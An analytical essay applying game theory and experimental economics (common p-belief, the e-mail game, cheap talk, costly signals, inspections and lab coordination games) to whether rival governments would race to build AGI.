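Governments learn about each other from fallible sources, so they can seldom expect full common knowledge. A long run of confirmations is not an adequate substitute. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced a more useful standard. For a given probability p, such as 75 per cent, a fact is *common p-belief* if each player believes it with probability at least p, believes with probability at least p that all the players do so, and so on. There are still infinitely many levels, but each allows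 some doubt.

How much doubt the two governments can tolerate depends on the payoffs. A sceptic with a race threshold of 25 per cent will hold if it is at least 75 per cent sure that its rival will. So if A's scepticism is common 75 per cent belief, there is an equilibrium in which both hold. Suppose each government holds exactly when A's scepticism is common 75 per cent belief. Monderer and Samet's theory implies that whenever this condition is met, each government is at least 75 per cent sure that it is met. Each is therefore at least 75 per cent sure that the other is holding, so it holds too.

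Morris and Shin show that A's scepticism cannot become common p-belief in the endless exchange for any p of one half or more, because at every stage the last sender thinks its message probably went missing. Each new level of belief requires one more message to arrive, and eventually one is lost.

A single message with no confirmation meets this condition. If the message arrives, B is certain that A is a sceptic, and A is 98 per cent sure that B has heard. Each further level of belief about the other's beliefs is held with at least 98 per cent confidence, so A's scepticism is common 98 per cent belief. A holds back without waiting for an answer because it knows none is due.

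Suppose, then, that the governments agree beforehand to stop after a fixed number of messages. Both can hold if every message arrives, since whoever sends the last one isn't expecting a reply. If an earlier message goes missing, the old argument applies and both race, or one races alone if only the last message is lost. The best chance that two sceptics will both hold is then:

| Messages in the exchange | If A had a 1% chance of being a believer | If A had a 30% chance of being a believer |
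|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 96% | 96% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% |
| 50 | 36% | 36% |
| No limit | 0% | 0% |

If the initial suspicion is 1 per cent, a single message does slight harm and a long exchange does great harm. At 30 per cent, which is above the race threshold, one message prevents almost all of the loss. In both cases, each further confirmation makes the outcome worse. These results assume that a believer stays silent instead of posing as a sceptic.

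A third party could replace the chain of confirmations. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate with only mutual knowledge if messages are rarely lost. In the AGI example, a government that hears from the mediator would be 98 per cent sure that its rival has heard too, and neither would be waiting for the other to reply.

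Some governments are safer than others under any system of communication. Morris and Shin use a theorem by Kajii and Morris about players who start from the same odds and update them correctly. If a fact has probability 1 − δ and p is below one half, then the probability that the fact is common p-belief is at least

1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

Two governments that put q at 1 per cent will hold if each is at least 40 per cent sure that the other will. If the chance that A is a believer is 1 per cent, the formula gives 1 − 0.01 × 0.6/0.2, or 97 per cent. However they arrange their messages, there is an equilibrium in which both hold at least that often. Governments that put q at 2 per cent need to be 75 per cent sure of each other, so the theorem does not give them this guarantee.

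### Clocks and crowds

Common knowledge can fail even if every message arrives. Morris and Shin consider messages that take an uncertain time to arrive. Suppose two governments, A and B, are already racing and would like to stop, but each will stop only when it is at least 75 per cent sure that the other has. A's message takes either no time or one day, with equal probability, and they have no shared clock. If B plans to stop y days after receiving the message, then y days after sending it A sees only an even chance that B has stopped, so A waits another day. If A plans to stop x days after sending the message, B has to wait x days after receiving it to be sure that A has stopped. So x would have to equal both y + 1 and y, which is impossible, and neither government ever stops. A calendar date removes this difficulty, which is a good reason for a joint pause to begin on a named day instead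 of "once the other side has begun".

Larger groups can have similar trouble. In *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026), each player needs to coordinate with its neighbours in a network and sees the evidence held by everyone within a certain distance. If the players stand in a line, each sees just one piece of evidence that a given neighbour cannot. Doubt about that piece never shrinks, however far everyone can see. It passes from neighbour to neighbour, and if coordination requires enough confidence, the safe action is the only rational choice. On a two-dimensional grid, neighbours' evidence differs by many pieces, which are predictable in aggregate, so the players can coordinate.

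The missing e-mail resembles the single piece of evidence on the line. B's confidence that A doubts AGI may therefore be more useful if it rests on hundreds of small observations, such as budgets, job advertisements and chip orders, than on one chain of confirmations. A could not know which of these B had noticed, but could be fairly sure that B had noticed enough of them.

### What an outside analyst could predict

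If both governments put q at 2 per cent and this is common knowledge, racing and holding are both *rationalisable*. An action is rationalisable if it is a best response to some belief about the rival's action, where the rival's action is itself a best response to some belief, and so on. One might hope that better intelligence about each side's beliefs would narrow this to one prediction.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, prove that any action that is rationalisable for a government in a model with a finite number of types can be made its only rationalisable action by changing its beliefs. The changes to lower-order beliefs can be as small as one likes, with larger changes only at very high orders.

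Suppose that A puts q at 2 per cent and is sure that B puts it below 0.5 per cent, which would make B a disbeliever that always holds. A then has to hold. Now suppose that B puts q at 2 per cent and knows that A does too, but is sure that A mistakes B for a disbeliever. B expects A to hold, so B has to hold as well. At the next level, A knows that both governments put q at 2 per cent, but is wrongly sure that B expects to be mistaken for a disbeliever. A therefore expects B to hold and has to hold too. The same reasoning extends to any number of levels. If the first mistake is instead to take B for a believer, every one of these governments has to race.

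Two cabinets could therefore have the same beliefs up to the tenth order and differ only at the eleventh, yet one would have to hold and the other would have to race. No intelligence service can find out what A thinks that B thinks that A thinks, eleven levels up, and A's ministers probably have no view on it. Weinstein and Yildiz conclude that, without this knowledge, an analyst can predict only what is true of every rationalisable action. In the AGI example, an analyst could say that a government above 4 per cent will race and that one below 0.5 per cent will hold. Predictions between those figures need an extra assumption about how the governments' beliefs are related. The 1.2 per cent threshold in the global game depends on such an assumption.

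How damaging this is depends on which beliefs are worth taking seriously. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that Kajii and Morris reach a different conclusion by requiring the starting odds, as well as the first several orders of belief, to be close to the original situation. Small doubts can then force players into the risk-dominant action but not out of it. Racing is risk dominant for governments at 2 per cent, so small doubts can still force them to race. Weinstein and Yildiz reply that many real situations have no agreed starting odds, only the beliefs people hold. That seems to describe two governments wondering about AGI better.

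Their theorem also assumes that every action could be dominant for somebody, so that no assumption about payoffs is beyond doubt. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, considers this assumption unnecessarily demanding in many settings. For example, if everyone knew for certain that no government could be a believer, nobody could construct the chain of beliefs that leads to racing. Heifetz and Kets (2018), in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté*, respond to the theorem by allowing for slightly naive players, in which case more than one outcome can survive small changes in beliefs.

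### Cabinets that stop early

A cabinet that has received twenty confirmations seems very unlikely to start a crash programme because the twenty-first is late. Ministers do not reason through forty levels of belief, and they would not expect their rivals to. This is a good objection to the prediction that two sceptics will certainly race.

A defender of the model can answer that two or three steps of reasoning may be enough. B needs one step to find silence suspicious, and A needs a second to worry that B has heard only silence. Neither step requires training in game theory. If the exchange consists of one report and one confirmation, the chain has only those two steps, and governments that stop there behave as the theory predicts.

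But governments that reason only a few steps would seldom have cause to race, whereas a race would be certain if they reasoned further. Suppose the number of confirmations is unlimited and both governments stop reasoning after three steps. B then races if it has received no more than one message, and a sceptical A races if it has received no confirmation. Both hold if at least three messages arrive, which happens 94 per cent of the time when each message has a 2 per cent chance of being lost.

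The accident is more common if messages often fail. A message between governments can arrive and still fail because an official files it or the leader takes it for propaganda. Suppose one message in five fails this way and the initial chance that a rival is a believer is 10 per cent. A government that hears nothing then puts that chance at 36 per cent, so the chain starts. With the same three steps of reasoning, two sceptics both hold only 51 per cent of the time. Experiments would have to establish how many steps people actually take, but under these conditions only a few are needed.

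To hold back from racing, a government that stops partway through the argument must also believe that its rival stops too. Even after twenty confirmations, A should still race if it sees more than a 25 per cent chance that B has followed the argument to the end or fears that A has. Most governments would probably find this absurd and not race. They would have less reason for confidence if they had sent one message and received no reply.

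## Messages, costly signals and third parties

The e-mail game assumes that a believer stays silent, but a real believer could pretend to be a sceptic, at no cost, in the hope that its rival would hold. A sceptic also wants its rival to hold, so both kinds of government have a motive to send the same reassuring message. If both send it, the message carries no information about which kind the sender is.

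Game theorists use *cheap talk* for messages that bind no one and don't directly change anyone's payoffs. Even a treaty is cheap talk if no court can enforce it. Baliga and Sjöström's second theorem (2004) shows that such talk can still sometimes prevent a race. They start from the worst case, in which the multiplier condition holds and even a tiny share of believers makes every government race. If the two governments first exchange public messages and believers are rare enough, the chance of a race falls from one to nearly zero in at least one equilibrium.

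### Who speaks softly

Governments cannot prevent a race simply by having those that lean towards racing admit it and the rest promise restraint. In such a scheme, every government with a net cost below some line speaks harshly and every government above it speaks softly. A believer will race anyway, so it picks whichever message is more likely to make its rival hold. It will speak harshly only if harsh words calm the rival at least as well as soft ones do. Baliga and Sjöström prove that no scheme of this kind can meet that requirement and also prevent a race, so both sides race whatever anyone has said.

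The equilibrium that does work has three groups. The "very tough" governments have the lowest net costs, and include all the believers and some sceptics who are nearly believers. The "fairly tough" come next. The "normal" governments have the highest costs and are the large majority if believers are rare. Fairly tough governments speak harshly, while very tough and normal ones both speak softly. The outcome depends on who meets whom:

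| | Very tough rival (soft) | Fairly tough rival (harsh) | Normal rival (soft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Very tough (soft)** | Both race | Both race | Only the very tough one races |
| **Fairly tough (harsh)** | Both race | Both hold | Both race |
| **Normal (soft)** | Only the very tough one races | Both race | Both hold |

Two harsh speakers can both hold because believers never speak harshly, so each has shown that it is not one.

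The earlier example, with net costs spread evenly from 0 to 4 and d equal to 5, shows why each group keeps to its part. Suppose one possible government in 400 is a believer. The rival then holds 89 per cent of the time after soft words, but only 3 per cent of the time after harsh ones. A believer therefore speaks softly and races. A normal government also speaks softly, since harsh words would nearly always lead to a race. A fairly tough government cares most about matching its rival, so it speaks harshly, after which it knows for certain what the rival will do. Its net cost of racing is too low to justify speaking softly and taking the 8 per cent risk that a soft-spoken rival is very tough.

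The messages stop fear from spreading because fairly tough governments don't send soft ones. In the nine-step example, each group of governments raced because the group slightly readier to race would. After two soft messages, a normal government knows that its rival is not fairly tough. The rival could still be very tough, but such governments are too rare to make a normal one race.

How well this works depends on how rare believers are. Without talk, every government in this example would race. With talk, the theorem's equations give:

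| Share of believers | Both hold | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 1% | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| 0.25% | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| 0.0025% | 98% | 2% | 0.5% |

A race becomes nearly impossible only if believers are as rare as one government in 40,000, and no intelligence service could establish that about a rival. At more plausible shares, talk is still much better than no talk, which makes a race certain. If 5 per cent of possible rivals are believers, a government that would lose a net 3.5 in a race loses only 1.5 on average when the two sides talk first.

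### Why the result may be fragile

Both governments have to interpret the messages in the same rather odd way. There is always another equilibrium in which both ignore the messages and race. There is also a second informative equilibrium, with the same three groups in different proportions, in which both governments hold only about half the time even when believers are vanishingly rare. The theory doesn't determine which of these equilibria the governments would settle on.

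The incentives can also be very weak. With one believer in 400, a fairly tough government with a net cost of 0.4 expects to lose 0.389 if it speaks harshly and 0.391 if it speaks softly and then races. A very small diplomatic penalty for harsh language would be enough to make it speak softly instead. If all fairly tough governments began to speak softly, the gap that protects normal governments would close.

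Talk also cannot expose a believer, because a believer will never send a message that gives it away. Baliga and Sjöström show that in every equilibrium where talk prevents some races, a normal government sometimes exchanges conciliatory messages with a very tough one and then faces a crash programme alone. They also cite the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1990 objection that promises are especially hard to trust in a stag hunt, since each player wants the other to cooperate whatever he intends to do himself.

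All this assumes that the two governments' costs are independent. When both are estimating the value of the same prize, talk may help less. Baliga and Sjöström mention a 2013 paper by Acharya and Ramsay, which found that communication might not defuse tensions in a global game.

Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of each way of speaking. They suggest that Britain was sincerely soft when Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" to Germany before the First World War, and that Hitler was insincerely soft when he signed a naval agreement in 1935 that he did not mean to keep. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it, which is roughly how a fairly tough government should behave in their model. These cases show that the three styles exist, but they do not test the model, because Baliga and Sjöström chose them to fit it.

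### Third parties who raise the alarm

Foreign analysts also listen to what a government's own citizens and officials say about AGI. *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2012) adds an outsider to the authors' conflict game, who can only make a public statement before the two governments choose. The outsider has influence in country A and knows how ready A's government is to race, but doesn't know how ready B's is. Everybody knows whether the outsider is hawkish and wants A to race, or dovish and wants A to hold. Both types prefer B to hold.

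Suppose that racing is a strategic complement, so each side is more inclined to race if it expects the other to. If A is certain to race or certain to hold, the hawk gains nothing by speaking and would only alarm B. The hawk speaks when A is wavering, meaning that A would hold if B were calm but race if B were alarmed. B understands this, so when it hears the statement, it concludes that A is about to race, and it races too unless it is a government that never races. A foresees this and races. The statement can have this effect even if it contains no new or true information about AGI.

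The hawkish outsider does harm even when it says nothing. Baliga and Sjöström compare its silence to the dog that did not bark in the Sherlock Holmes story. B infers from the silence that A is not wavering. A wavering government would have held back if there had been no outsider, so B has more reason to fear A once it rules that possibility out.

The earlier example in which one possible government in six never races shows how large the effect can be. With a hawkish outsider in country A, the model gives:

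| | A races | B races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outsider | 17% | 17% | 3% |
| Outsider speaks (26% of cases) | 100% | 83% | 83% |
| Outsider stays silent (74% of cases) | 60% | 51% | 30% |

The overall chance that both countries race rises from 3 to 44 per cent. Every kind of government in either country would be better off without the outsider, including those in A that share its views.

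This power depends on what the outsider knows and wants, and on what B believes about both. B must think the outsider knows its own government's leanings, or B would learn nothing about A from its statement. A hawk who did not know them might also misjudge the moment and leave A holding while B raced. The outsider must also dislike alarming B, so that it stays quiet when A is not wavering. A lobbyist who wanted a crash programme at home and didn't care what foreigners did would make such statements all the time, and B could ignore them. The statement must be public, since it influences A only by frightening B. An AI company known to be close to the cabinet might fit this description.

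On this theory, an alarm is a mildly reassuring sign about the government of the country it comes from. Baliga and Sjöström apply this to attacks on India by militants sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence service. They take the attacks as a sign that the service thought Pakistan's leaders were not committed hawks, since it would not have needed to provoke India if the leaders were already committed.

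The two governments could in principle agree to ignore the outsider, and the basic model always has an equilibrium in which they do. But an appeal to stay calm is cheap talk, which a believer would make as readily as anyone. A leader who ignores a provocation may also look weak at home. If reacting would make the leader sufficiently more popular, and some further conditions hold, the calm equilibrium disappears.

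A dovish outsider cannot undo the damage under strategic complements. It wants both governments to hold, so it would always send the more soothing message, and no one would learn anything from it. Under strategic substitutes, the hawk is powerless because a statement that alarmed B would make A back down. The dove can use this reaction. It speaks when A would otherwise race but would back down against an aggressive rival, and its statement reveals that A will back down. B then becomes more likely to race, and A holds. B gains and A loses, and peace may become more or less likely overall.

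### What a signal has to cost

Statements are equally easy for every government to make, but an action can require one kind of government to give up more than another. In Kydd's spiral model, not building weapons can reassure a rival because a greedy state that did the same would give up a chance to expand. But a government that cannot afford a crash programme reveals little about its beliefs by not starting one.

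In a race for AGI, a believer gains more from being trusted than a sceptic does. In the main example (W = 50, L = 200, s = 1 and c = 2), a sceptic might put q at 2 per cent and a believer at 10 per cent. If the rival is alarmed and races, either will race too and lose 2. If the rival trusts them and holds, the sceptic also holds and gets 0, a gain of 2. The believer races alone and gets 5 − 2 = 3, a gain of 5. A sceptic therefore could not prove its good intentions by publicly burning 1.9, because a believer would be willing to burn 4.9 for the same trust.

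The sacrifice has to weaken the crash programme itself. Suppose a government gives up equipment worth 1 to it in ordinary use, and without it a crash programme would have only a tenth of its former chance of success. Racing alone is now worth 0.5 − 2 to the believer, so a believer that made the sacrifice would hold as well. The rival still cannot tell which kind of government it faces, but it no longer needs to. The drawback is that a government without the equipment would struggle to respond if the rival raced after all.

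### Promising not to abuse the prize

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar conclusion about a different danger. They ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries not to start a preventive war over American AI. Their model is a game with two states. State A is going to acquire a decisive advantage through AI, and only A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, meaning whether it would gain by using the advantage to crush State B. The game has three steps:

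1. A learns its own type and chooses a signal.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. An attack ends the game at a cost to both.
3. If B has not attacked, A obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it.

Patell and Guest examine four kinds of costly signal, using a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek:

| Signal | When A pays | Can it separate the two types? | Can it hold back an aggressive A? |
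|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever A does later | No | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever A does | No | No |
| Tied hands | Later, if A breaks its promise | Only in a special case | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if A keeps its promise | Only in a special case | Yes, if the refund is large enough |

Suppose each side would lose 20 in a war, an aggressive A would gain 100 by exploiting its advantage, and B would lose 200 if A did so. An aggressive A would accept a sunk cost of up to 120 to avoid an attack now and exploit its advantage later. A restrained A would accept at most 20, because it would rather fight than lose more. An aggressive state will therefore bear any sunk cost that a restrained state will bear.

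If A instead faces a penalty of at least 100 for breaking a promise, even an aggressive A does better to keep its word. Both types then make the promise and keep it, so B can safely choose not to attack without knowing which type it faces. The two types act differently only if the penalty is at least 120 and an aggressive A would prefer a war now to leaving its advantage unused. The aggressive A then refuses to promise and B attacks it, so a signal that reveals A's type is not necessarily better for peace than one that binds both types.

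Patell and Guest doubt that any familiar penalty would be large enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with a decisive advantage could disregard foreign opinion. A sum that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. Patell and Guest consider putting something valuable in escrow, such as AI chips that Americans could use remotely but that were housed in a country the United States does not control. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. They acknowledge that this is far outside ordinary policy, and that an aggressive state might take the chips back.

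A state's type can also change. In their model, B attacks even a state it knows to be restrained if it thinks the chance of that state turning aggressive before the advantage arrives is above a certain limit. With the numbers above, the limit is 20/200, or 10 per cent. If an adversary put the chance at 4 per cent a year, the cumulative chance would reach the limit within three years.

The same limit makes reassurance easier when B has doubts about the technology. If B thinks there is an even chance that a decisive advantage is possible, an even chance that A will get it, and a 30 per cent chance that A would abuse it, the combined risk is 7.5 per cent and B does not attack. Patell and Guest think this kind of uncertainty is more realistic than the hardest case, in which everyone is sure the advantage is coming. A rival that is sceptical about AGI has the same kind of uncertainty.

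In their game, only one side has anything to hide, and the danger is a preventive attack rather than a second crash programme. The game is still relevant to a race, because a government that trusted its rival not to abuse AGI would have less to lose by coming second. If a promise not to abuse AGI cut L in the main example from 200 to 100, the race threshold for a government at 2 per cent would rise from 25 to 50 per cent.

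If A is a sceptic, though, measures of this kind might make the rival more confident of A's restraint but also more confident that A is a believer. Patell and Guest warn that special rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest that such weapons are on the way. Similarly, a government that put its chips in escrow in case it acquired AGI would look very much like one that expected to acquire it.

### What inspectors would have to show

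Inspectors might be able to count chips or check the purpose of a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, but they cannot inspect a cabinet's estimate of q. In the simple model they don't need to, because evidence that the rival is keeping to the ordinary pace would be enough. But a believer that has not yet started racing would pass an inspection today, so inspections must be frequent, and a government must have time to respond after the rival fails one.

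Patell and Guest discuss what such evidence would require for AI in connection with the promises of restraint they consider. Inspectors must show that the AI systems they know about do not have the forbidden abilities or tendencies, and that no other systems exist. Showing that no others exist is harder because inspectors must rule out secret data centres, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Evidence about the known systems can also go out of date, since anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo some of the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

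Computing capacity is also ambiguous. Suppose A puts the chance that B has a crash programme at 20 per cent, and then discovers a huge new data centre. B would build one with probability 90 per cent if it had a crash programme, and 60 per cent if it only wanted to sell cloud services. The chance of a crash programme rises to

(0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 27 per cent.

This is weak evidence, but it raises a government's estimate from 2 per cent to above 25 per cent, the threshold at which it would race. If inspectors could then assess what the data centre was for and were right nine times out of ten, a reassuring report would lower the estimate to 4 per cent.

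AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot observe each other's progress nearly well enough for deterrence to work. It responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who expect states to deter one another from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too close. This requires each state to know how close the others are. The usual indicators are computing power, chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms, which are hard to detect by satellite. It may also come in sudden bursts or be spread over a dozen laboratories.

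The commentary's main example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built the model with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using, and senior American officials said it surprised them. This is one case, and the surprise was about a product that DeepSeek then published, but it shows that counting a rival's chips can give a misleading picture of what it can do.

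Two sceptical governments need less information than this sabotage scheme requires. Each only has to notice the other's crash programme before its head start becomes decisive, without measuring how far away superintelligence is. A programme that needs vast quantities of chips and electricity is hard to hide. But if better algorithms made a crash programme cheaper, they would both lower the race threshold and make the programme easier to hide.

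### Openness and secrecy

In the main example, more openness can reduce the number of races or increase it, depending on how suspicious the government was to begin with. Suppose that A, at 2 per cent, sees a 30 per cent chance that B is a believer and expects B to hold otherwise. Under secrecy A races, and B has to respond. If A could see which kind of government B was, the two would race only 30 per cent of the time. If A's suspicion is instead 20 per cent, A holds under secrecy, so the two never both race. With openness, they would both race in the 20 per cent of cases where B is a believer. A would still prefer to know, because its expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.4.

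States also have good reasons to keep secrets. Patell and Guest point out that the details that would convince a rival that an AI system is harmless may also help it build a better one. This could make racing easier for the rival and so lower its race threshold. Spies who watch for a crash programme can also steal methods, and AI Frontiers notes that the state being spied on would find it hard to tell the two activities apart. A state under threat of sabotage would also give its rival a list of targets if it accurately reported where its data centres are and how far they have got. It therefore has a motive to hide or understate its progress, and its rival, knowing this, will discount even a truthful report of slow progress.

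These objections apply mostly to disclosing how a system works. A government could disclose how much computing power it has and what it uses that power for, while keeping its algorithms secret. That would do little for a state that fears sabotage. But for a sceptic whose large data centres really are used for cloud services, it would remove the most likely cause of a false alarm without telling the rival much about how to build AGI.

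## What experiments show about fear of a rival's move

The theory predicts that players will give up a good joint outcome because they fear a partner will, and that they will follow a chain of reasoning about each other's fears to its end. Economists have tested both predictions by paying students to play the games.

Players in the first experiments below choose between two options. One is safe, like racing in the AGI example, and the other, like holding, pays well only if other players choose it too.

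### Thresholds in groups of fifteen

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2001), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested a global game based on models of currency crises. In the experiment, 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona played in groups of 15. Each player could take a sure payoff of 20 or 50 points, or gamble on a payoff of Y, a number the computer drew between 10 and 90. The gamble paid nothing unless enough of the group took it. In most sessions, it needed ten players when Y was 42 but only six when Y was 57. Everybody saw Y in 13 of the 25 sessions. In the other 12, each player saw only a private estimate within 10 points of Y.

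The students did use thresholds. Among first-time players, 92 per cent of strategies fitted a rule of gambling above some value and playing safe below it. The average thresholds in the main version of the game were:

| Sure payoff | Theory, private estimates | Observed, private estimates | Observed, everyone sees Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42 | 42 | 38 |
| 50 | 66 | 57 | 53 |

The theory's predictions were almost exactly right when the sure payoff was 20. When it was 50, players took the risk of relying on each other at values where the theory predicted they would take the sure payoff. In the AGI example, this corresponds to holding back when, according to the theory, they should have raced.

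Groups in which everybody saw Y settled on a threshold quickly and coordinated slightly better than groups with private estimates, even though the theory allows many outcomes when everybody sees Y. *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004), the published version of the study, reports only small differences in behaviour between the two kinds of session. Taking away common knowledge made players a little more cautious but did not turn general trust into general distrust, although in theory it can.

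When Y was public, the players' thresholds fitted a belief that each of the other players would gamble with probability two thirds. Heinemann and colleagues found this fit only after seeing the data, so it needs a new test. A government with the equivalent belief would put the chance of its rival racing at one in three. In the AGI example, this would raise the threshold from 1.2 to about 1.7 per cent, and two governments at 2 per cent would still race.

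Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2009) measured this kind of uncertainty more directly by finding the sure payment that players would accept instead of relying on others. Players as a group were again fairly predictable, although the games had several equilibria. In *Information acquisition and self-selection in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino let players pay for more precise private information. Players who chose more precision set lower thresholds than the theory predicts, and those who chose less set higher ones. So caution may depend partly on what sort of player chooses to be well informed, which the theory leaves out.

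### Two players and fifty rounds

In *Equilibrium selection through incomplete information in coordination games*, Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter (2007) had people play in pairs, which is closer to the situation of two governments. Each player could play safe and receive X, or trust the other player and receive 80 if both trusted and nothing otherwise. X was 50, 60, 70, 80 or 90. When X is 50, a player should trust unless the chance of the other playing safe is above 37.5 per cent. When X is 90, playing safe is better whatever the other player does. If each player has only a rough private signal of X, a four-step elimination argument implies that both players should play safe, whatever their signals.

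At the start, players with private signals trusted each other about as often as players who knew X. Over about 30 rounds with changing partners, those with private signals learned to play safe. By the end of the 50 rounds, even players with the signal most favourable to trust chose to trust only about 12 per cent of the time. Over whole sessions, they chose to trust 33 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for players who knew that X was 50.

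A second version kept the 37.5 per cent threshold but cut the loss for choosing wrongly from 30 or 50 points to 12 or 20. The theory predicts the same result as before. Of the eight groups with private signals, four ended up playing safe, two ended up trusting, and two remained divided.

Nothing in the players' choices or written comments suggested that anyone had worked through the four steps. Players seem to have stopped trusting because partners had left them with nothing. Cabrales and colleagues conclude that Rubinstein was partly right to doubt that real people would play his e-mail game as theory predicts.

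This matters for AGI because no government will get 30 rounds of practice at racing. The experiment supports the global-game prediction for rivals who meet repeatedly and have a lot to lose each time. It gives much less reason to expect that two governments would reason their way into a first crash programme. However, governments have experience of other rivalries, and a cabinet that remembers a broken treaty may already have learned to distrust rivals.

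### A few believers in the laboratory

Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model on 160 students in Birmingham. Each student played once, with an anonymous partner, and chose between "Option X" (build weapons) and "Option Y" (don't). There were three types of player. Players knew their own type and how common each type was, but not their partner's type.

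The gains from building, in points worth 50p each, were:

| Type | Share of players | If the partner holds | If the partner builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | +2 | +8 |
| Fairly aggressive | 40% | −0.1 | +5.9 |
| Normal, version 1 | 50% | −4 | +2 |
| Normal, version 2 | 50% | −3 | +3 |

These payoffs separate greed from fear as motives for building. Only the aggressive players, who correspond to believers, could earn more by building when their partner held back. The others would lose by doing so, so their only financial reason to build was fear that their partner would build.

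Each version had 40 players who could not communicate, four of them aggressive. In version 1, 22 built, and in version 2, 26 did. So at least 18 players in the first and 22 in the second built even though they could gain from it only if their partner built too. Some may have misunderstood the game or wanted to finish ahead of their partner, but fear is the most likely explanation for the majority. Players who expected their partner to build were also more likely to build. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Khan asked about expectations after the choice, when players might have wanted to justify it.

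Fear should spread further in version 2 than in version 1. In version 1, a normal player should build only if the chance of their partner building is above 67 per cent. The aggressive and fairly aggressive players make up only half the group, so building can stop with them, at 20 players. In version 2, the normal player's threshold is 50 per cent and the multiplier condition holds, so all 40 players should build. The number who actually built differed by four between the versions, which could easily be chance.

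This apparent failure of the theory comes from a weak test. If all the aggressive and fairly aggressive players build and nobody else does, a normal player in version 2 gains only about 8p by joining them, an incentive few people would notice. In version 1, everybody building is also an equilibrium, so the theory did not rule out a high figure there. The experiment does show that far more people build than have a reason to want the weapons for themselves. With four believers among 40 players, building spread to more than half the players but stopped well short of all of them.

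### Three minutes of chat

The other 80 students played the same two versions after chatting with their partner by computer for three minutes. They could write anything except threats, insults or details that identified them. In each version, only three out of 40 then built, compared with 22 and 26 without the chat.

This is better than Baliga and Sjöström's theory allows, since in that theory believers always build. Each version had four aggressive players but only three builders, so at least one aggressive player in each held and gave up at least £1. These players may have felt bound by what they had typed, or liked their partner. A government that expected a decisive prize would give up much more than £1 by holding, so the experiment probably overstates how well talk would restrain such a government.

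Khan also tested Baliga and Sjöström's later theory about provocative outsiders by adding a third party who could recommend an action to the players. In some versions, more players chose the aggressive action after a recommendation, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Khan suggests that the players may have ignored the recommendations, which is also an equilibrium in the theory. The experiment therefore did not support the large effect that a hawkish outsider has in the theory.

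### How many steps people take

Khan suggests the multiplier condition made so little difference because the players could not follow the chain of beliefs. The chain in this game is short, since a normal player only has to see that aggressive players will build and that fairly aggressive players will therefore build too.

Other experiments measure how far people carry such reasoning. In a game Rosemarie Nagel used in 1995, each player picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to match some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. A player who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick 33. A player who expects others to pick 33 should pick 22, and only endless reasoning leads to zero. Heinemann and colleagues cite this study and two others as evidence that people fail to reason beyond three levels. Cabrales and colleagues add a 1996 experiment by Sefton and Yavaş, who altered a coordination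 game so that many rounds of elimination led to a single solution. Players most often reached a different outcome.

Limiting reasoning to three levels seems to stop the nine-step spread described earlier. If governments reason only three levels beyond the believers, two sceptics both race about 5 per cent of the time, instead of every time.

But this calculation assumes that a government begins by supposing that only believers race. A cabinet that has not thought hard about its rival might begin with a vaguer suspicion. With the same costs and payoffs, the share of governments that race depends heavily on where they start:

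| Levels of reasoning | Start: only believers race | Start: one in three rivals races | Start: even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% | 65% |
| 2 | 18% | 59% | 83% |
| 3 | 27% | 76% | 100% |

The middle column starts from the belief that fitted the behaviour of the groups of 15. The last column starts from the crude assumption that the rival is equally likely to race or not. In both, three or fewer levels of reasoning are enough to make most governments race.

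So the limits on human reasoning make it hard to believe that a race would grow from one believer in 400 through 21 steps of logic. They protect much less against a race if governments are suspicious to begin with, because the number of steps people can manage then matters less than their first guess about the rival. The experiments on depth of reasoning are little help in predicting what a cabinet would guess.

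### An AI race between people

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play a game about AI itself. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), which Fernández Domingos and Han also co-authored, describes the game's rules and results.

Two players act as companies developing AI. In each round, both choose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe development moves a company forward by 1 and unsafe development by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more in that round, whatever the other company does. After the fifth round, the race has a one in five chance of ending each round. The company in front at the end wins 100 points, or the two split the prize if they are level. But the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything it has earned. A company that always chose unsafe development would face a setback risk of 10, 60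 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game, and one that chose it half the time would face half that risk.

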